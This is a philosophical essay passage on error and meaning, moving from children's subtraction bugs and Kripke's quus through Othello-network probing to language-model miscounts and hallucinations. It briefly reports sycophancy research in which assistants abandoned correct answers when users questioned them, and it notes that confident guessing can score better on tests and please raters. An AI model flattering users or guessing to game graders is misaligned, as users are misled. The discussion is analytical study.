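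A well-known bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller one is on top. For 52 − 37, a child with this bug does 7 − 2 = 5 in the units column and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens column, and writes 25. The correct method is to borrow a ten, which makes the units column 12 − 7 = 5 and the tens column 4 − 3 = 1, so the answer is 15.

This problem is actually a poor test for the bug, because the units digit is 5 either way. A child who borrows a ten but forgets to take it away from the tens column will also write 25. Other problems separate the two mistakes:

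| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows but leaves the tens unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| 64 − 28 | 36 | 44 | 46 |
| 78 − 35 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

Suppose a girl answers 25, 26, 44 and 43, and the same rule predicts her answers to new problems. Neither guessing nor random slips would produce this pattern. It would also be strange to say that she has no concept of subtraction, since she works column by column, finds differences between digits, and gets the right answer whenever no borrowing is needed. Her procedure is the one her teacher taught her, with one part wrong. So she can have a specific false belief, that this procedure gives the number left over when you take one number from another.

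The rule alone doesn't prove that she has this belief, because we could define an operation that gives 25 for 52 and 37 and say that she performs it perfectly. To decide, we need to know what she thinks her answers are for. Suppose she has 52 marbles, gives away 37 and counts 15 left. If she takes this to show that her written answer was wrong, then she meant that answer to be the number left. The same goes if she adds 25 and 37, gets 62, and is puzzled that it isn't 52. Like Burge's patient, she accepts a standard that her answer fails to meet, though she can discover the failure without asking an expert.

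If she sees no conflict between her result with the marbles and her answer on the page, she is less likely to share our concept of subtraction. She may think of written subtraction as something done with digits at school, unrelated to how many things are left.

### Whether a language model can defer

A language model seems well placed to meet Burge's membership condition, because it learned its words from the community's texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument that this is enough. On this view, a speaker's use of a word has its conventional meaning if she acquired the word by interacting with a community that has a history of using it with that meaning.

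Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a speaker must also intend to defer, as Kripke required for names. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They think any such intention would have to be little more than an intention to be part of the community, and they see no clear argument either way about whether a model could have it.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, this isn't specific enough. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, she can repeat the report without knowing whether it was an animal or a piece of sports equipment, relying on the original speaker's meaning. Usually, though, she has one kind of bat in mind, and that determines which kind her sentence is about. They argue that a model can't have one kind in mind in this way because it encodes "bat" as the same vector for both kinds.

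This is true only of the model's starting vector. Later layers revise it in context, as Millière and Buckner note, so the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that nothing inside the model could distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't prove that the model intends anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts could end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They use the example to deny Lederman and Mahowald's claim that a model's outputs depend on whether text is intelligible. The example is compatible with the words of the model trained on English having their English meanings. Burge's patient is also the same inside in two communities but has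 different beliefs in each. If a community helps to determine what its members mean, we should expect cases where the same internal states go with different meanings.

The patient picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading and never came across anything to suggest that it couldn't occur in the thigh. A large model, however, has probably processed the definition many times, so if it misapplies a common word, we can rarely explain the mistake by saying that it never encountered the right use. The model is more like a child who still uses some other method for subtraction after a teacher has explained borrowing.

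Deference also can't give beliefs to something that has none. The patient already had many beliefs about his joints and pains, and the community's use of "arthritis" helped determine what they were. A parrot that learned to say "arthritis" in a doctor's waiting room would have acquired the word from the right community, but that wouldn't give it beliefs about arthritis.

### True and false corrections

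If a model says that 52 − 37 is 25 and the user replies that it is 15, the model will usually agree. This looks like the readiness to accept correction that Burge's patient showed. But the model may agree because the people who ranked its answers during its later training preferred answers that agreed with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. Later models may be firmer, but a model's agreement is hard to interpret unless we know how it responds to false corrections.

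A person can accept a false correction and still be deferring. Burge's patient took the doctor's word without checking it, and he would presumably have believed a doctor who was wrong. But he probably wouldn't have changed his mind just because a stranger asked whether he was sure. Deferring to a practice requires giving more weight to people who know it than to people who don't.

We can begin by comparing two rates. Let *t* be the proportion of true corrections a model accepts when it was wrong, and *f* the proportion of false corrections it accepts when it was right. Here are two invented models:

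| Model | *t* | *f* | *t* / *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1.06 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |

The ratio measures how strongly the model's agreement supports the hypothesis that its first answer was wrong. The models look the same if we see only true corrections, but A's agreement is almost no evidence that its first answer was wrong, because A agrees with nearly everyone.

Model B's good judgment may not come from deference, though, since it could redo the subtraction to check who is right. To test for deference, we would need a question the model can't settle for itself, such as how engineers use a newly coined technical term. We could then give it the same correction from the committee that defined the term and from an anonymous commenter, and see whether it gives the committee more weight.

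Corrections during training don't provide this kind of evidence. They last longer than corrections in conversation because they change the weights, but the training algorithm makes these changes whether or not the model is ready to accept correction.

For arithmetic, it is more useful to check what else changes after the model accepts a correction. Suppose it has been subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and a user tells it that 52 − 37 is 15 and explains borrowing. If it then gives 36 for 64 − 28, it has probably corrected the procedure. If it still gives 44, it has accepted the user's number without seeing what was wrong with its own. A child can make the same mistake, and her teacher would explain subtraction again with marbles rather than conclude from one such failure that she doesn't know what it is.

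## Error as evidence of a different concept

The girl who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger could be correctly performing a different operation. No teacher would take this reading seriously, but it is hard to say what rules it out. Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this difficulty, with the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke defined a function he called "quus":

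x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose Ruth has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that in the past she meant quus by "plus", so if she wants to go on using the word in the same way, she should say 5. She can't refute him with her past answers, because plus and quus give the same result for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56. If she had worked with larger numbers, the sceptic would have chosen a higher limit. Any record of sums is finite, so some version of quus always fits it.

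The sceptic asks whether any fact determines what Ruth meant, not how she could find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he allows her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't point to a fact that makes "plus" mean addition, he concludes that there isn't one.

Ruth might reply that she learned a rule: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that yields 5 whenever either heap has 57 marbles or more. He can do the same with any other rule she cites. Kripke argued that she can't answer the sceptic by appealing to a mental image, a special feeling of meaning addition, or what she is disposed to answer. He called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". In the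 solution he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, he stopped looking for the missing fact and tried to explain why we may still say that people mean addition.

An engineer who wonders whether a network has learned addition has a more ordinary problem. She takes it for granted that the network computes some function and wants to know which. By the rules of probability,

P(plus | record) / P(quus | record) = [P(plus) / P(quus)] × [P(record | plus) / P(record | quus)].

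If both hypotheses predict the whole record with certainty, the last fraction is 1, and the record doesn't change her opinion. She has to rely on what she already knew, such as that nothing in the training made 57 special. She can also ask the network for 68 + 57, though Ruth's sceptic would consider the answer irrelevant. Hypotheses like quus are sometimes reasonable for a network. If no number in its training had more than three digits, it might well handle four-digit numbers differently, so she should test it on those.

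Suppose she finds that the network answers 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. She knows which function describes its answers, but she can still say either that it means quus and is right, or that it means addition and is wrong about large numbers. Asking it for more sums won't settle which interpretation is correct.

### The price of making everyone right

An interpreter who follows Wilson's rule of maximising true beliefs will say that the network means quus, and she will treat any other mistake the same way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 different sums and gets 40 of them wrong. If "plus" means addition, 960 of its answers are true. Suppose "plus*" is the function that gives the model's own answers to those 1,000 sums and the ordinary total for every other sum. If the model means plus*, all 1,000 answers are true. If it later answers one of the sums differently, the interpreter can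 make the definition depend on the date. So if she may use any concept she can define, no subject is ever wrong.

Treating every error as evidence of a different concept also makes it impossible to correct anyone. A boy who changes his answer to 27 + 15 from 32 to 42 would only have exchanged one concept for another. He would have learned nothing about the original sum, and he and his teacher would never have disagreed. Attributing plus* to the model leads to bad predictions too. Plus* agrees with addition outside the 1,000 sums, so a model that used it would make no mistakes on new ones, but a model that got 4 percent of its sums wrong will probably get some new ones wrong.

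Quine defended a different-concept reading of disagreement about logical laws. *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* discusses what he called the deviant logician's predicament, in which someone who tries to deny a law of classical logic only changes the subject. If a man says that it is raining and not raining, Quine would conclude that he doesn't mean *not* by "not". Many readers thought Quine was going back on his earlier argument that no sentence is true purely because of what its words mean. If nobody can deny a law without changing what "not" means, the law seems to be true for exactly that reason.

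A defender can read Quine's remark as repeating his advice to translators, to suspect a mistake in the dictionary before a mistake by the speaker. The remark is more plausible on this reading, but it becomes a judgment of probability, which other evidence can outweigh. In McGee's case other evidence does outweigh it, because his opponents also find his election example puzzling. If he simply had his own concept of "if", it would be hard to explain why they bother to answer him.

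Quine's remark better suits the intuitionists, logicians and mathematicians who don't accept every statement of the form "A or not A". Until someone proves or refutes Goldbach's conjecture, they won't assert that it is either true or not true. They explain "or" and "not" in terms of proof, and hold that to assert "A or B" one must be able to prove A or prove B. In 1933 Kurt Gödel proposed a translation of intuitionist logic into classical logic with an added expression for "it is provable that". A classical logician can use this translation to see why intuitionists accept some laws and reject others. Here the different-concept reading makes the intuitionists right, but it also fits what they say about their own words and predicts which other laws they will reject.

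### Reasons to stop short

The complexity of plus* counts against it only if we measure the concept by itself. Plus* has 40 exceptions written into it, but someone who says that the model means addition has to list those same 40 answers as errors. A full description of what the model wrote therefore needs the list on either reading. Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same thing about preferences, where a complication could move from what Ana wants to how she chooses without making the whole account much longer.

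Lewis's preference for natural properties does this, and it favours plus over quus as well. Kripke had rejected simplicity as an answer to the sceptic because he thought it could help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but couldn't supply the fact. Lewis can reply that the greater naturalness of addition is part of what *makes* it true that Ruth means addition, rather than evidence that she does. That answers the sceptic, but it makes what Ruth means depend partly on a ranking of functions that she may know nothing about.

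But simplicity doesn't exclude every deviant reading. The boy who forgets to carry works out 7 + 5 = 12, writes the 2, works out 2 + 1 = 3, and gets 32. Adding without carrying is a legitimate operation. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the result, and computers constantly perform the binary version. If the boy means this operation by "plus", 32 is correct.

As with the girl and her marbles, the rest of what he thinks counts against this reading. Without carrying, 19 and 1 make 10, and he presumably doesn't expect a pile of 19 marbles to shrink when he adds one. Quus fails a similar test, because it breaks the second of Peacocke's rules for "plus", that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. With n = 10 and m = 56, the left side is 10 quus 57, which is 5, and the right side is (10 quus 56) + 1, which is 67. If Ruth accepts the rule for all numbers, she doesn't mean quus. Her other inferences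 are therefore good evidence about which function she means, provided that she means one. But they don't answer the sceptic, who will ask how she knows what she meant by "all".

The boy also shares the word with other people, and his readiness to let his teacher correct him is, as with Burge's patient, a reason to count his answer as a mistake. But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the whole community, which has also done only finitely many sums. Kripke's own solution still relies on the community. On his account, other people may say that Ruth means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, but nothing about Ruth alone would justify them in saying so.

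### Languages that nobody could translate

Quus and addition without carrying are strange, but we can define them in a line or two of English. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asked whether there could be concepts so different from ours that we couldn't express them. Philosophers, linguists and historians had often said that other cultures or earlier scientists had a different conceptual scheme, meaning a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson proposed that two languages express the same scheme if we can translate one into the other. Speakers would then have a completely different scheme if we couldn't translate any significant part of their language into ours.

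Suppose explorers find creatures that make patterned noises, and every attempt at translation fails. Any evidence that the noises can't be interpreted seems to be equally good evidence that they aren't speech. Davidson agreed, but thought this conclusion needed more support than a stipulation that any language must be translatable into ours. He added that speech depends on complicated beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright, for example, must intend to represent himself as believing it. The explorers can hardly attribute such a belief to a creature without translating its noises, and unless they can attribute such beliefs, they have little reason to think it is asserting anything.

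Someone might try to show by small steps that an untranslatable language is possible. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian may seem to tell us so, but if what he tells us makes no sense of Plutonian, we should wonder whether we have understood his Saturnian.

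Davidson's argument is strong as a claim about what we could have reason to believe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917-2003)* states its conclusion as the claim that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. To conclude that no such concepts exist, Davidson also needs the premise that any speaker is interpretable, which Ludwig found unsupported. Translation is also a stricter test than understanding, since a medieval monk could have learned modern physics even though he couldn't have translated a physics textbook into the Latin he knew.

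Davidson accepted partial differences, because we can describe them using what we share. In his example, a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" a little differently from us and has made no mistake about the boat. We can consider both explanations only because we agree with him about boats, masts and much else. Davidson thought there was no general principle for deciding whether to attribute such a difference to belief or to meaning.

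We also can't tell from words alone whether a speaker has different concepts from ours. Davidson imagines a government minister who orders people to stop talking about thoughts and emotions and to name states of the body instead. People might adopt the new words but use them exactly as they had used the old ones. Likewise, neither fluent English nor an odd vocabulary would show whether a language model has our concepts.

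### Alien languages and alien content

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems use language, and asks how different their languages could be from ours. A system might have a word like "grue" for a category we find bizarre. Eklund doesn't count this as alien, because "grue" is still a predicate and works in a sentence as "green" does. He is interested in structural differences: a language might have no names or predicates, or its sentences might describe the world without having truth conditions.

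Agustín Rayo describes a language whose signs are all of one kind. A string of these signs picks out a set of possible worlds, much as the numbers in a map reference together pick out a place. No single sign refers to or describes anything. Eklund thinks it is unclear whether this is a language and, if so, whether it is really alien. It is easy to match strings with sets of worlds, but more may be needed for the strings to represent anything. A language can also look stranger than it is. In one of Eklund's examples, "Socrates Plato" is a complete sentence, but it means only that Socrates is identical to Plato.

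An AI system might present the opposite problem if its sentences look like English but have a different underlying structure. Eklund takes this possibility from Gabe Dupre's argument that deep learning systems are unlikely to process language as people do. But he calls the possibility speculation, and notes that a system with no special faculty for language could still learn to use English sentences with their actual structure.

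Eklund believes that alien languages are possible. He concedes that all the proposed examples may fail, and relies on there being no good argument against the possibility. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't undermine Davidson's claim about evidence. If we know which worlds a string in Rayo's language picks out, we can often state in English what the string means, even though none of its signs corresponds to an English word. A language without truth conditions would be a harder case for Davidson, because his interpreter works by finding the conditions under which sentences are true.

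Cappelen and Dever argue against Davidson more directly. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, and traffic and crime figures, and identifies a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease, or it may fit none of our categories. In another example, a map-making system keeps redesigning its methods until people can't recognise the results as maps.

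They offer two replies to the view that translation must always succeed. First, we might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still have no category that matched its own. Second, Davidson's style of translation requires a subject with beliefs and desires. An AI system may have none, in which case we can't apply the method to it.

The data-mining example supports the reply about sorting, but it involves only a partial difference. We know that the system is classifying things and which patients and birds it has picked out. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we could introduce a new word, "gloobish", for the factor. If "gloobish" meant "has whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", we could use it at once but would know no more than before. They would prefer it to stand for the feature itself, as the patient's word "arthritis" stands for arthritis although he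 partly misunderstands it. They aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way. But if we can learn a new category from examples or from an expert, the lack of a ready translation doesn't show that we can't understand the category.

The reply about beliefs and desires is more fundamental, though it fits awkwardly with Cappelen and Dever's main argument that ChatGPT has both. Davidson would say that a system without beliefs has no concepts, alien or otherwise. Rejecting this requires a theory, such as Millikan's, on which content comes from something other than rational belief. So the possibility of wholly alien content is not an independent argument against the rationality constraint, because anyone who accepts the constraint will deny that the system has any content.

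Cappelen and Dever also mention possible evidence from inside a network. Researchers used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One unit seemed to respond to truth, skin or sun. It might represent a single category that people don't have, or it might serve several familiar purposes. Most of the descriptions explained little of what the units did. Cappelen and Dever rightly do not claim that these results show alien content. A poor description may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one yet.

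### Whose disc is it?

Researchers did find a better description for the Othello network. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. One player places black discs and the other white, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The lists did not include colours, and nobody gave the network the rules. It still learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent.

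Li and colleagues then tried to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. So the network seemed to represent the colours non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board by changing the categories. Because the network predicts moves for both sides in turn, they tested whether it represents each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, while the best linear probe for black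 and white classified only 75 percent correctly.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. Suppose for simplicity that the network stores just these two numbers, and that a linear probe says "black" whenever am + bt + c is greater than 0. To be right about black discs it needs

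a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

and adding these shows that c must be positive. To be right about white discs it needs

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet all four conditions. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply *m* by *t*, and so work out the colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

If an interpreter took the network's "mine" state to mean "black", she would find the network right on black's turns and wrong on white's. This apparent systematic error disappears if she attributes the concept "mine" instead. An interpreter who maximised truth would make the same change, but other evidence also supports it. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations towards "mine", "yours" or "empty", the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. After they changed a disc's owner, it made an average of 0.10 errors about which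 moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 if they left the activations alone. They also found components of the network that attended only to every other move. The new categories suit the task too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's.

The network's moves alone could not have revealed this, because a network that tracked black, white and whose turn it was could make exactly the same predictions. An intervention at a single turn could not have revealed it either, because changing a disc from black to white on black's turn also changes it from "mine" to "yours". The success of Li and colleagues in altering the colours therefore fits both descriptions. Telling the categories apart takes at least two turns, since a black disc that nobody captures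 stays black but alternates between "mine" and "yours".

The result doesn't prove that the network lacks information about colour, because the non-linear probe could recover it. We can conclude that the network represents ownership rather than colour only if we assume that the form that is easier to read off is the one that counts. There is some reason to assume this, since the rest of the network can also use linear information more easily. But Nanda and colleagues are cautious about the assumption. They imagine a system that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

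The word "mine" also suggests that the network thinks of itself as a player, which the experiment didn't show. The network has no side in the game, and "belongs to the player whose turn it is" fits the results equally well. The network may not always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board correctly. But altering the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it may use more than one method.

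Chalmers describes the network as representing black and white tiles. If a proposition is made up of concepts, this description is at best incomplete, because "the disc on e4 is mine" and "the disc on e4 is black" contain different concepts. But some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. If it is black's turn, the two sentences are true in exactly the same situations. On that view, the researchers who looked for black and white had found the right content but read it in an awkward way.

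## Error as malfunction

If a pocket calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, we say that it is broken, not that it computes quus, because its makers built it to add. An error is a malfunction only relative to what the system was supposed to do. We can't infer this standard from the system's behaviour alone, because the behaviour includes the error.

### What Ruth would answer

Perhaps the standard comes from what someone *would* answer. On the dispositional account of meaning, Ruth means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum whenever she is asked for "x plus y", much as a glass is disposed to break when hit. She had never added 68 and 57, but she would have said 125 if asked, so she didn't mean quus.

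Kripke objected that nobody has dispositions for every sum. Some numbers are so long that Ruth would die before she finished reading them, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything she would say. Simon Blackburn replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Ruth's disposition may extend to numbers she could never reach, just as a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be exactly the same on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ruth would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but it doesn't follow that she has the potential to be world champion. A language model has a similar limit, because some numerals have more tokens than it can take in at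 once.

Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries and so says that 19 plus 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. More generally, Kripke thought that dispositions settle only what someone *will* say, not what she *should* say given what she means.

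A natural reply is to count only the answers people give in good conditions. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that Ruth means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering drugs, is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she does more sums. Neither condition mentions meaning, so the definition doesn't look circular.

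According to the encyclopedia, one can argue that the dispositionalist account is still circular. Ruth might mean some other function and keep giving sums by mistake. To rule this out for every other function, we would apparently have to include her meaning addition in the definition of a normal situation. A dispositionalist can fairly reply that, on his theory, meaning addition just is giving sums in these conditions, so there is no further possibility to rule out.

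Smith is a harder case because he can be sober, rested and well fed and still say 28. To count his answer as wrong, we would have to treat his failure to carry as interference. But failing to carry interferes with addition and not with addition without carrying, so we can't call it interference until we know which of the two he means.

Ordinary slips raise the same problem. Suppose a clearheaded bookkeeper gets one sum in a thousand wrong throughout her life. Her ratio of wrong answers to right ones never approaches zero, so by Warren's definition she doesn't mean addition, unless we count whatever causes each slip as interference. A language model whose weights no longer change is in the same position, because if it gets 1 percent of sums wrong now, it will keep getting about 1 percent of similar sums wrong.

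### A machine that can break

Ruth might try to answer the sceptic by building an adding machine and saying that she means whatever function it computes, but a machine can break. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that a machine that shows 125 for 68 + 57 may be a working adding machine or a faulty quus machine. If it shows 5, it may be a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine. Feser reports Jeff Buechner's point that it doesn't help to ask what the machine would have shown if it hadn't malfunctioned, because we can't answer that until we know which of its responses are malfunctions.

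In practice we decide whether a machine has malfunctioned by asking what its designer intended, and Kripke thought that the designer's intention settles the question. He remarked that a designer might even have planned to use slipping gears or melting wires, so the same event could be a fault in one person's machine and correct operation in another's. He pressed the point in a 1984 lecture on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, as a state of a computer is defined by its program. *Kripke on functionalism* (2016) explains his largely unpublished views from a transcript. If a physical thing runs one program rather than another only because a designer intended it to, functionalists need to explain what makes it true that a brain runs a particular program.

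We can sometimes work out a machine's purpose without meeting its designer. The Antikythera mechanism is a corroded Greek device found in a shipwreck. Researchers have worked out much of what it was for, partly because the numbers of teeth on its gears match astronomical cycles, and they can tell damage from design. But they were inferring its makers' intentions, and a trained network has no makers in this sense.

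Engineers write the instructions for multiplying a network's activations by its weights, and these give a clear standard for malfunction at that level. A chip that returns the wrong product has malfunctioned. But a network can output 32 as the sum of 27 and 15 even when every multiplication is correct. Training produced the weights, and nobody specified what they should do with this sum.

### Adding wrongly or doing something else

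Philosophers of computing call it "miscomputation" when a system computes but gets something wrong. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify such cases by the level of design or implementation at which they arise, and conclude that malfunction in the usual sense is only one type. Petricek (2015), in a talk also titled *Miscomputation*, lists physical faults, invalid implementations, invalid specifications and cases with no specification.

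Intel's Pentium chip shows why the levels matter. In 1994 users learned that it gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a table built into it lacked a few entries. No part had broken. The chip used its table correctly, and other chips with the same table made the same mistakes.

A device that computes one function wrongly always computes another correctly, just as a model that adds wrongly computes plus* correctly. We can't tell from the device's outputs which description to use. We can look up the specification for the Pentium, but a network's method of adding is one of Petricek's cases with no specification.

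When a network makes a mistake, it may be useful to ask whether it has the means to get the right answer and something stopped it from using them. One could instead conclude that a network on chips that work properly never miscomputes, and that we should blame its training for all its mistakes. This is consistent, but it may be less useful because it puts temporary interference in the same category as a lasting misunderstanding.

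### Allowances for people and for models

Cognitive scientists ask this question when they distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that psychologists apply the distinction to people's successes as well as their failures, since a student can succeed by cheating without being competent, or panic and fail despite being competent. They argue that researchers studying language models use it almost only to explain away successes, and treat failures as evidence that the model lacks competence.

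Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of factor that can make a competent model fail:

- *Auxiliary task demands* are extra things a test requires. A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", but choose wrongly when someone asks it which is the better sentence.
- *Computational bottlenecks* limit how much work a model can do before it answers. In one example, someone puts glow sticks in jars and then needs larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model first favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but favoured "glow sticks" when it could run more internal steps.
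- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when one process disrupts another. Researchers trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 can be 3. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still spoiled its results on new sums until further training removed them.

The last example is the closest to malfunction in the ordinary sense, because researchers could distinguish the general method from the memorised answers that interfered with it. But training had rewarded the memorised answers too, so we can't tell from the history of reward alone which process was supposed to produce the answer. We call the memorised answers the interference because we take the task to be addition in general, not just the sums in the training set.

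The example about grammar comes from Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked the models which word was more likely to come next. Comparing the probabilities directly nearly always gave better results. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like predicting a word.

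Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and that its answers to questions are performance. This fits grammar, since a model that has learned English grammar should give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities. It fits arithmetic less well, because a common mistake may have a high probability, and because a model that writes out the steps of a long sum often does better than its immediate probabilities would suggest.

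These models are now old, and Hu and Levy didn't test chat models, because OpenAI didn't reveal their token probabilities. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank repeated the comparison in 2024 with models of several sizes. Millière and Rathkopf report that the direct method again gave different and often better results. Hu and Frank found the largest gap in smaller models, so it may be smaller in the best current ones. But a wrong answer to a question about grammar is weak evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

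The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. He said that a person who misreads a sentence may recover with more time, but that more time doesn't help a model, so its failures show a lack of competence. Later evidence counts against this claim. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which the same model solved a problem it had previously failed when it could write a longer chain.

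Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that some people have also used the distinction to exclude language models from linguistics, arguing that the models capture only how people use language and not the competence behind it. He thinks this may be premature.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Letter-counting mistakes are a good test of these ideas. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. Other models did no better, and some answers were as high as 7.

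A model that miscounts letters in "DEEPSEEK" may have received the word in pieces (D, EEP, SEE and K), as can happen with "strawberry". Someone who had only heard the word "queue" might also miscount its letters. It would be strange to infer from such errors that these models had a different concept of *letter* or of *how many*. On this view, the failure lies in the input, and the concepts are intact.

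But the input can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues report that a related model, DeepSeek-R1, reliably counted letters by first spelling out the word. It could evidently spell words that reached it as tokens, so the spelling was available to it even though the input didn't show it. The models were also instructed to give just the number, which left them no room to spell anything out. So the mistake may come partly from the input and partly from a computational bottleneck.

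We can check this without first deciding what the model means by "letter". If it counts correctly when someone puts spaces between the letters, the error probably came from the way it received the word. If it still counts three Ds in D, E, E, P, S, E, E, K, we need another explanation.

### Whether a false birthday is a failure

With letters, everyone agrees on the right answer and on what the model was supposed to do. For a model's false statements in general, it is less clear what the model was supposed to do. Its function might be predicting text, pleasing the people who rate it, passing tests or giving true answers.

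Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. People call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

A model that has only learned to predict text will produce them even if everything in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave an early version of the argument, and the later paper extends it. Suppose we mix true statements with an equal number of false ones, and use a model's probabilities to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

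error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The result assumes that there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, it sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. Its error rate in sorting is then about ½, and the result implies that if it always names a date, it will almost always name a wrong one.

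They also estimate how often this will happen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to have missed many others.

A system could avoid these falsehoods by looking up answers in a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". But it would be very bad at predicting text, because people seldom write like that.

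When a model that is only supposed to predict text produces a false date, it has not necessarily malfunctioned. Strictly speaking, its task is to assign probabilities, and spreading them over many dates may be the best it can do with its training data. The false date appears only when a program picks one of those dates.

Later training can give the model another task, and the same answer then fares differently:

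| What the model is supposed to do | A confident false date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Predict text | Not a fault, if people usually give a date there | A fault, if it says so more often than people do |
| Pass tests marked right or wrong | Scores 0, but guessing was the best policy | Scores 0 for certain |
| Please raters | May succeed, if they can't check it | May disappoint them |
| Answer truly | Fails | Avoids a falsehood |

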